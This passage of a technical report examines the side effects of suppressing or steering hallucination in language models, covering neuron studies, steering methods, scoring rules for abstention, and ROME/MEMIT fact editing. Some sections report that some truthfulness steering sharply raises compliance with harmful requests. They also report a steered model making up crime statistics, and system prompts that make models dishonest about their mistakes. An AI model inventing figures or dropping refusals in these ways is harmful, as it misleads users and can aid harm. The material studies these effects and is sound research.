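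Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B covered "neuron poles", the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

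Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to a neuron's role spreading to related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, measured how much of a model's neuron activity matters at any moment. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks ("experts"). Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active and that most have a single or dominant role, though they accept that some are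 polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At 21.5%, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five, so permanently removing a typical neuron would affect a lot of text, though the effect on most tokens might be tiny.

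The dispute affects where testers should look for side effects. If neurons combine unrelated things arbitrarily, damage could appear anywhere, and only very broad testing would find it. If Cammarata is right, most of the damage should appear in related contexts, and a good description of a neuron would help testers find that damage. But even a neuron with one clear function can be involved in both true and false statements. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic*, and switching it off might weaken correct answers about the ship as well as invented ones.

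Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their example of the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author doesn't count towards this 1%, because the neuron adds only one concept in each case.

Removing the neuron permanently would still affect both contexts, even though they never occur in the same prompt. A tester could easily overlook the connection, because the automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

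Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. Removing enough neurons to stop a model from making one false statement may therefore make it less likely to produce true ones about the same subject.

### When a few units matter a great deal

Damage doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of units removed. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of units whose removal would make a model collapse. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed the top-ranked units one by one. They use "neuron" to cover much more than the hidden units discussed so far, and count more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters.

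In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as the answer to a question about the capital of France was 0.74 with the first critical unit zeroed, 0.46 with two zeroed, and 0.000005 with all three zeroed. Someone who tested only the first two removals would have seen a less probable but still correct answer, with no sign that a third removal would reduce its probability to almost zero.

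Most small sets of units do less damage than this, since Qin and colleagues searched specifically for the most damaging ones. Suppressing nine H-Neurons lowered Gemma's trivia score by only 2.4 percentage points. Qin and colleagues' result is mainly a warning for anyone who adds units to a suppression list step by step, because each new list needs its own test.

### Measures of fluency and ability

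Researchers use several measures to check for this kind of damage, and each can miss something important.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts a text | Rare but serious errors, and fluent false statements |
| KL divergence | How far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's | Whether the change is good or bad |
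| Repetition | How much of a reply repeats earlier text | Nonsense that doesn't repeat itself |
| Benchmark scores | The share of correct answers on a fixed test | Damage to long replies and to untested abilities |
| Judged coherence | Another model's rating of the text | Anything outside the judge's instructions |

If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, its perplexity is

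exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better. The exponent is the loss, also called cross-entropy.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a serious error. Suppose suppression cuts the probability of one token in 1,000, such as a surname, from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the rest alone. The loss rises by log(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.007, so perplexity rises by only 0.7%, even though the model will now almost never produce that name.

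The meaning of a perplexity score also depends on which text is scored. Qin and colleagues used existing text, which tests whether the changed model can still predict normal writing. Researchers can also let the changed model write and have the original model score the output. This can detect strange wording, but a model stuck in a loop may score well because its next words are easy to predict.

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities directly. If *P* is the original model's distribution over next tokens and *Q* is the changed model's, then

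KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log(P(token)/Q(token))

with the sum running over all possible tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the changed model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. A successful repair should produce some divergence on questions that used to lead to hallucinations, because the model now responds differently. KL divergence is therefore most useful on unrelated prompts, where the model should behave as before. Like perplexity, it can hide rare failures when researchers average it over many tokens.

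*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition across the turns of a conversation by the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn and the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared. Both shares naturally rise as a conversation gets longer, so they mean little unless compared with those of the unmodified model.

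Benchmark scores can barely change even when a model's text becomes incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six traits, including hallucination. For every trait except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell only modestly after coherence had begun to collapse. Perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence in Qwen.

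A judge's coherence score can be a poor measure of fluency when the target is hallucination. The judge in Izawa and colleagues' experiments also considered whether a response was free of hallucinations, so a change that made the model hallucinate less could raise its coherence score even if the writing was no clearer. Herbster and colleagues avoided this by asking their judge only about fluency, structure and grammar.

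### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as steering directions for traits such as hallucination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). As Izawa and colleagues describe the method, researchers ask a model 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts (background instructions). In one hallucination pair, the first prompt tells the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know, and the second tells it to acknowledge its limits. The persona vector is the average difference between the model's activations under the two kinds of prompt.

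The vector therefore comes from a model that is inventing things because it was instructed to. The process inside that model may differ from what happens when a model makes a factual error without being instructed to.

Developers can subtract the hallucination vector while a finished model runs, or they can use it during fine-tuning. The second method, preventative steering, adds the vector while the model trains on data that would teach it to hallucinate. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. After training, developers remove the vector before using the model. Chen and Arditi recommended this method in September 2025 because it preserved MMLU scores.

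*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and on two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for hallucination.

| | Steering after training | Steering during training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The original assistant | A model learning from hallucinated answers |
| Hallucination score at the highest strength | Below 6% | About 70 to 95% |
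| Coherence | Above 89% in the Qwen models; 40% in Llama at the highest strength | Flat or slightly higher |
| MMLU | Not measured | Changed by at most 2.1 points in any run of strengths |

The original assistants scored only 4 to 34% on the two traits before steering, while fine-tuning without steering raised the scores to between 89 and 100%. Steering during training therefore had to counter much stronger traits, so these results don't show that steering after training suppresses hallucination better. The missing MMLU scores also prevent a direct comparison of how much each method reduces general ability. Izawa and colleagues measured MMLU while steering finished models, and hallucination was the only trait for which it fell by more than 0.5%.

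Steering after training is the closer comparison for a model already in use. The steering strength that left both Qwen models coherent reduced Llama's coherence to 40%, so an operator can't safely copy a setting from one model to another.

Preventative steering also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. With the hallucination vector at its highest strength, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and by even more in the Qwen models. This improvement probably offset damage done by the fine-tuning data. But with the sycophancy vector, the success rate in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Neither change showed up in the MMLU or coherence scores.

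### Steering strength and its cost

Stronger steering generally has a larger effect but does more damage. For example, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B to make the model's behaviour worse, then rated the coherence of its responses to 313 harmful requests on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Steering strength | Responses scoring above 50 for coherence |
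|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 |

At strength 1, where the text was intact, only one response showed the misaligned behaviour. A narrower intervention might offer a better range of strengths, but these results show that text can break down quickly once the intervention is strong enough.

The damage can also appear in benchmark scores. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description of a behaviour and finds sparse-autoencoder features to change. They used it to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. Coherence is scored from 1 to 5.

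| Model | Method | MMLU accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No change | 64.1% | 4.57 |
| Llama 8B | Prompting | 66.2% | 4.62 |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | No change | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Llama 70B | Prompting | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

The damage varied widely between styles. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made its responses concise but 24.7% when Auto Steer made them educational, which is about the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Some of the loss may reflect formatting failures, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag.

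The large drop in MMLU accuracy seems to conflict with Izawa and colleagues' finding that accuracy barely changed. One possible reason is that Sprejer and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing before answering, so incoherent text could affect the answer. The two studies also used different steering methods, so the test format may explain only part of the difference.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that prompting did less damage than steering. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the topic was 44.0 and about 80. Steering worked well for personality traits but poorly for roles that required knowledge, such as imitating a public figure. Hallucination depends heavily on knowledge, so steering may be less effective at reducing it than at changing personality.

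To compare methods fairly, researchers need to account for the damage each one does. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts the strength of each method until coherence is 80, then compares how strongly the model shows the desired trait. It also uses AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates the presence of a concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2 and takes the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of

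3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 1

If any score is zero, the result is zero, so a strong effect can't make up for unreadable text, as it could if researchers added the scores.

### Reducing the damage

A fixed steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength according to where each input's activations lie within the model's usual range. It reports accurate control on classification tasks without the generated text collapsing.

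Herbster and colleagues instead steer only the tokens that appear to need it. For each token, they measure the position ρ of its activation vector *h* along a steering direction *d* of length 1. In the method that preserved ability best, a token below a threshold *m* changes to

h + 2α(m − ρ)d

and tokens at or above the threshold stay the same. With *m* at 0 and α at 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.2 moves to 0.2, and a token at 2 doesn't move.

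They tested this method on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that made the models dishonest about their mistakes or dismissive of distressed users. Conditional and fixed steering both largely restored the desired behaviour. But fixed steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended replies even at its best settings, and it increased repetition in conversations of five or ten turns. In the ten-turn conversations, which tested compassion, replies under fixed steering also became less coherent from turn to turn, a decline that single-question tests would miss.

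The side effects of conditional steering still depend on how close ordinary text is to the threshold. Another method from Herbster and colleagues moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target. When they used it to steer Llama for honesty, general ability fell because many neutral tokens from the benchmark prompts were near or below the threshold. The same could happen with hallucination if the detector gives many correct answers scores similar to those of false ones.

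Intervening on a different part of the model can also reduce the damage. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer of each main model that strongly influenced all six traits. Steering only those heads gave the best balance of trait control and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. Steering the residual stream after a feed-forward block caused the steepest fall in coherence. In Qwen, zeroing the most influential heads in a few layers sharply reduced the traits but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

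This is good evidence that some interventions can have far fewer side effects than others. But in the larger models tested, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, such heads appeared in several layers, so an operator might have to change more of the model. The suppression tests also used system prompts that instructed the models to show each trait. The tests therefore show that the heads can counteract an instruction to hallucinate, but not that the heads would prevent a mistake such as giving the wrong date for Kalai's birthday.

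## The cost in helpfulness

An edit can make a model less useful even if it leaves the model's knowledge intact. The model may decline questions it could have answered, hedge correct answers, or dispute correct statements from users. Tests that require an answer to every question can miss these problems.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a way to quantify this, based on their explanation of why models guess.

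### Why models guess

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training data. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration.

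The estimate doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and output "I don't know" to all others. Fine-tuning could also teach a language model to abstain, but most tests discourage abstaining. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure.

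Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Letting the model search for information doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

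Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each false answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. With *t* at 0.9 the penalty is 9.

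Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold *t*, because no single model can be best for every threshold if it doesn't know which one applies. Permanently suppressing the circuit has this problem, because it makes the model more cautious by a fixed amount for everyone, whether the user is checking a drug dose or looking for ideas.

### Counting the lost answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 wrongly. Suppression turns 180 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones into abstentions.

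| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 630 |
| False answers | 300 | 120 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 250 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 70% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the model answers | 70% | 84% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 400 | 510 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −200 | 270 |

The change looks like a loss of seven points on an ordinary benchmark, but like a large improvement with a penalty of 3 per false answer. The two versions score the same at a penalty of 70/180, or about 0.39 (a *t* of 0.28), because the 70 lost points then equal the penalty saved on 180 false answers. Someone who plans to check every suggestion might set the penalty at 0.2, and the unmodified model then scores higher, 640 to 606.

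The break-even threshold is the share of blocked answers that were correct. Suppression blocked 250 answers, of which 70 were correct, so the threshold is 0.28. Blocking a group of answers is worthwhile if the share of correct ones is below *t*. An operator who knows how harmful a false answer is can therefore judge an intervention from the blocked answers alone, provided that the other answers stayed the same.

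The score can improve even if the intervention doesn't pick out false answers. If the model declined 250 questions at random, it would give about 525 correct and 225 false answers, and at a penalty of 3 its score would rise from −200 to −150. Declining all 1,000 questions would raise it to 0. At that penalty, almost any extra caution improves the score of a model that is right only 70% of the time. It is therefore more useful to compare the score of 270 from targeted abstention with the −150 from random abstention at the same rate.

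A hedged answer such as "It may be Lisbon, but check" doesn't fit neatly into this arithmetic, because it gives the user a correct answer along with the work of checking it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out such cases. An operator who counted every hedge as a correct answer would overlook that extra work.

### How often current models guess

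Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the rate is the share to which it gave a false answer. In the example above, suppression would lower it from 100% to 32% (120 out of 370).

The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

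| Model | Developer | Effort | Month | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | October 2026 | 4% |

These finished products differ in many ways, so the figures show how widely models vary but not why. They do show that a model can be capable without guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on AA-Omniscience when it came out.

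The rate can also change a lot between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests most of the improvement came from the model abstaining more often. The rate rose to 59% with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis has revised the test since its launch, and small differences between dates may mean little.

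A low hallucination rate does not always mean a model is good. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines nearly everything it can't answer and may know little. The rate also doesn't measure how many false answers a model gives overall, which depends on its accuracy too. A model with 60% accuracy and a 50% rate answers 20% of all questions falsely, as does a model with 80% accuracy and a 100% rate.

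When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it made the same complaint as Kalai and colleagues about scoring that doesn't penalise errors. It added that attempts which might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features, but that a model should never make up facts. Its overall Intelligence Index now partly rewards abstention. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and the share of non-guesses for 5%.

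With those weights, the suppressed model in the example would get 6.3 + 3.4 = 9.7 points towards its index score, compared with 7 for the unmodified one. That 2.7-point gain is large, given that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to lower hallucination. Developers therefore have some reason to make models more cautious and to accept losses that the index doesn't measure.

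### Following users and documents

The compliance tests of Gao and colleagues count certain responses as faults, but very similar behaviour is often exactly what a user wants.

| Counted as a fault | Similar behaviour that users want |
|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | Going along with a hypothetical question or a story |
| Following a fabricated passage | Answering from a document that is newer than the training data |
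| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Accepting a valid correction |
| Fulfilling a harmful request | Answering a harmless question on a sensitive subject |

The second row matters most for businesses, because many of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. If a company appointed a new chief executive after the model's training ended, the model should give the new name from the retrieved press release rather than the old one it learned in training.

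In the misleading-context test, a passage contradicts what the model has learned, as a true update would, but the passage is false. Gao and colleagues count less agreement with such passages as greater robustness. Unless the model can distinguish false passages from true updates, making it rely more on its memory will reduce errors on false passages but add errors on true updates. The document's source or plausibility may help the model distinguish them, but a neuron that simply increases the tendency to go along with the prompt would not use those clues.

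Switching off H-Neurons may do little harm to retrieval, but the benefit would also be small, since the estimated effect on compliance was only about 3 percentage points. A stronger method of reducing over-compliance would probably also cause a larger loss of justified reliance on documents, unless it could distinguish that reliance from over-compliance.

### Refusing harmful requests

If over-compliance is a single tendency, reducing it should make a model refuse more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they scaled H-Neurons. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that other methods of making a model more truthful made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

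They first tested inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads, and TruthX, which edits activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more accurate on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then trained a small addition to the model's weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a direction for hallucination. They steered the model along this direction at different strengths, with negative values pushing it away from hallucination. The table gives the share of harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject, that produced a response that another model, Llama Guard 3, classified as unsafe.

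| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The loss of safety is far from proportional to the gain in accuracy. At a strength of −2, accuracy is 1.2 points higher and the unsafe rates are still below 3%. At −3, accuracy is 5.8 points higher, but the model complies with more than a quarter of the requests in one set and two-fifths of those in the other. An operator who tested safety at −2 and then raised the strength slightly for more accuracy would lose most of the protection without a gradual warning.

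Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that support both hallucination and refusal. For each head, they measured how much its removal lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer and of the correct one. If removal lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the correct one's by 0.2, the head contributes 0.3 more to the wrong answer. They did the same for refusals and harmful responses, and found a notable overlap between the heads that contribute more to wrong answers and those that contribute more to refusals. When they disabled the top 20 heads in the overlap, the model produced many more unsafe responses.

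That last test confirms that the heads contribute to refusal, which was the researchers' criterion for choosing them. It doesn't show that the same heads cause hallucination in ordinary use. Strong steering might also damage refusal more generally, just as steering has reduced coherence in other experiments.

Another possible explanation is that the steered model becomes more willing to provide information whether or not it is true. The paper illustrates truthful behaviour with a question about race and crime. The ordinary model declines to answer, and the "truthful" one gives crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up. A change that replaces refusals with confident statistics has not made the model more truthful, even if it raises the model's score on a test of misconceptions.

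The two sets of results can both be right, because they concern different parts of the model. H-Neurons were identified by comparing right and wrong trivia answers, while this direction came from training a model to repeat misconceptions. An operator therefore can't predict from the label "hallucination" whether refusals will rise or fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to find refusal features in the overlapping heads, and then remove from every training update *g* the part that lies along those features:

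g − (projection of g onto the refusal features)

The protected updates were tested while training the model on commonsense questions. Ordinary LoRA training raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 67.2% to 76.4%, but it also raised the unsafe rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the protected updates, accuracy rose to 75.1% and the unsafe rate fell to 0.6%. When the training data included harmful examples, the unsafe rate was 55.2% with ordinary LoRA and 4.0% with the protected updates.

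So the overlap is not a fixed limit, at least for fine-tuning. But accuracy on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%, and the method needs a trained autoencoder and a set of harmful prompts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same protection would work when an operator steers a finished model as strongly as in the table.

### Creative work

Users often want a model to invent things. A story about a wizard needs people and places that don't exist, and a suppression that is always on would apply to the story as well as to trivia questions.

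In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three existing methods of reducing hallucination in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured divergent thinking, the ability to produce varied ideas. For programming problems, they used the share of techniques in a model's solution that did not appear in about 30 human solutions. For stories, they used how rarely the text repeated sequences of words.

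| Method | How it works | Typical change in divergent thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft | Up about 2 to 8%, with a peak of 12.5% in the smallest model |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The model receives relevant documents | Little consistent change; programming only |
| DoLa | The model's final scores for each token, minus the scores from an earlier layer | Down about 0.5 to 2.5% on programming and 2 to 8% on stories |

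The percentages are relative, so a fall of 8% takes a score of 0.50 to 0.46. The story measure is crude, because text can avoid repetition without containing any new ideas, but the direction of the results is still informative. DoLa comes closest of the three to suppressing something inside the model, and only DoLa reduced variety. Banerjee and colleagues found that activity in early layers was the best predictor of creative solutions, which may explain why subtracting an early layer's scores reduces variety. Chain of Verification adds a check afterwards and leaves the model's internal processing unchanged.

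Studies of models' internals also link creativity to hallucination. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) found a broadly consistent trade-off between the two across layers and model sizes. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, changed individual components of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the output of one attention head, or a quarter of one feed-forward block, with its average, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then removed the ten components that mattered most for creativity, one at a time, and tested the effect on trivia and search-engine questions.

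Removing several of the ten components made the answers more accurate than removing almost any of 200 randomly chosen components did, and the answers stayed about the same length. This is a better result for factual accuracy than most of the H-Neurons experiments produced, and it came from a search with a different aim. But the researchers highlight only the components whose removal clearly helped more than removing random ones, so many components that support creativity may have no such effect on accuracy.

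Glazer and colleagues also built a steering direction for creativity. They gave the models three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and asked for either a straightforward story or one that avoids the obvious plot. The direction was the difference between the two kinds of response. Adding it made stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it did the reverse. Its cosine with a hallucination direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. By the formula for overlapping features, projecting out the hallucination direction would remove 55% of the creativity direction's squared length in Qwen and 48% in Llama.

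The overlap is probably a little less specific than these numbers suggest. As a control, the researchers used a direction for sentiment in film reviews, which should have little to do with either. Its cosine with the hallucination direction was −0.13 in Llama and −0.39 in Qwen. Directions calculated this way can evidently align somewhat even when their subjects are unrelated.

The trade-off might be acceptable in a model that only answers factual questions. For a general assistant, Glazer and colleagues suggest separating creative and factual modes, for example by routing requests differently. That would help with trivia and fairy tales, but a short story about Marie Curie needs both invented dialogue and the right dates for her Nobel Prizes.

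## What fact editing shows about side effects

Model editing is the most studied way of trying to change a trained model precisely. Most of this research concerns single facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and researchers have standard ways to measure what else changes when they alter one. A fact is a much narrower target than a tendency to hallucinate, so if editors can't change one fact without side effects, an operator should be wary of expecting to suppress a whole tendency without them.

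### How ROME changes one fact

Many later methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats the output matrix *W* of a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is the list of the block's neuron activations at one token, and its value, *Wk*, is what the block adds to the residual stream.

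At the end of a person's or building's name, the activations act as a key for that subject, and the output carries facts about it. Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer by tracing where the model recalls facts. This involves adding noise to the subject's tokens, so that "Seattle" becomes less probable, and then restoring one internal state at a time to see how much of the probability returns.
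2. To get the key *k*\*, the researcher averages the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
3. A numerical search finds a value *v*\* that makes the model predict "Paris" while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
4. A formula changes *W* so that the key *k*\* now produces the value *v*\*.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through feed-forward blocks.

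The formula in the last step is

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix *C*, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. The change is "rank-one" because it can only move the block's output along one line, the direction of Λ. Switching off a single neuron is also a rank-one change to *W*, since it sets that neuron's column, the vector *v*, to zero. ROME instead adjusts many neurons' vectors at once.

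The formula also determines the side effects within the block. Any other key *k* receives a share of the full change equal to

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose a block has two neurons, the edited key is (1, 1), and *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first neuron is usually much more active than the second. An input with the key (1, 0) receives 10% of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 90%. Without *C* in the formula, each would receive 50%. ROME therefore reduces the side effect on common inputs but increases it on rare ones. No choice of *C* can remove the side effect, because the edited key is the sum of the other two and their shares must therefore add up to 100%.

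### The standard measures

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of the usual measures with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The last row of the table adds a logical consequence.

| Measure | Test after the edit | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | Baseball |
| Generalisation | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | Baseball |
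| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | Still basketball |
| Fluency | Any text about Jordan | Normal prose, not "baseball baseball baseball" |
| Logical consequences | "How many players does a team field in Michael Jordan's sport?" | Nine instead of five |

The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. If an edit changes Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, a model that answers "tennis" would still pass as long as it gives baseball a higher probability than basketball. An edit counts as specific if the original answer stays more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

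The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did far better than fine-tuning on specificity. Knowledge Neurons is the closest of these methods to suppressing H-Neurons, because it finds the neurons that seem to contribute to a fact and changes their output weights. It rarely changed the target fact, and it damaged neighbouring facts more than ROME did.

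ROME and a more restrained version of fine-tuning got almost the same automatic fluency score, which falls when text is repetitive. But 15 volunteers who compared the two methods' texts tended to find ROME's somewhat less fluent.

### Protecting existing knowledge

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from the mass-editing paper, changes thousands together by looking for the change Δ that minimises

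‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ and V₀ hold the existing ones. This is another case of a target loss plus a preservation loss. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same goal. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error.

The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

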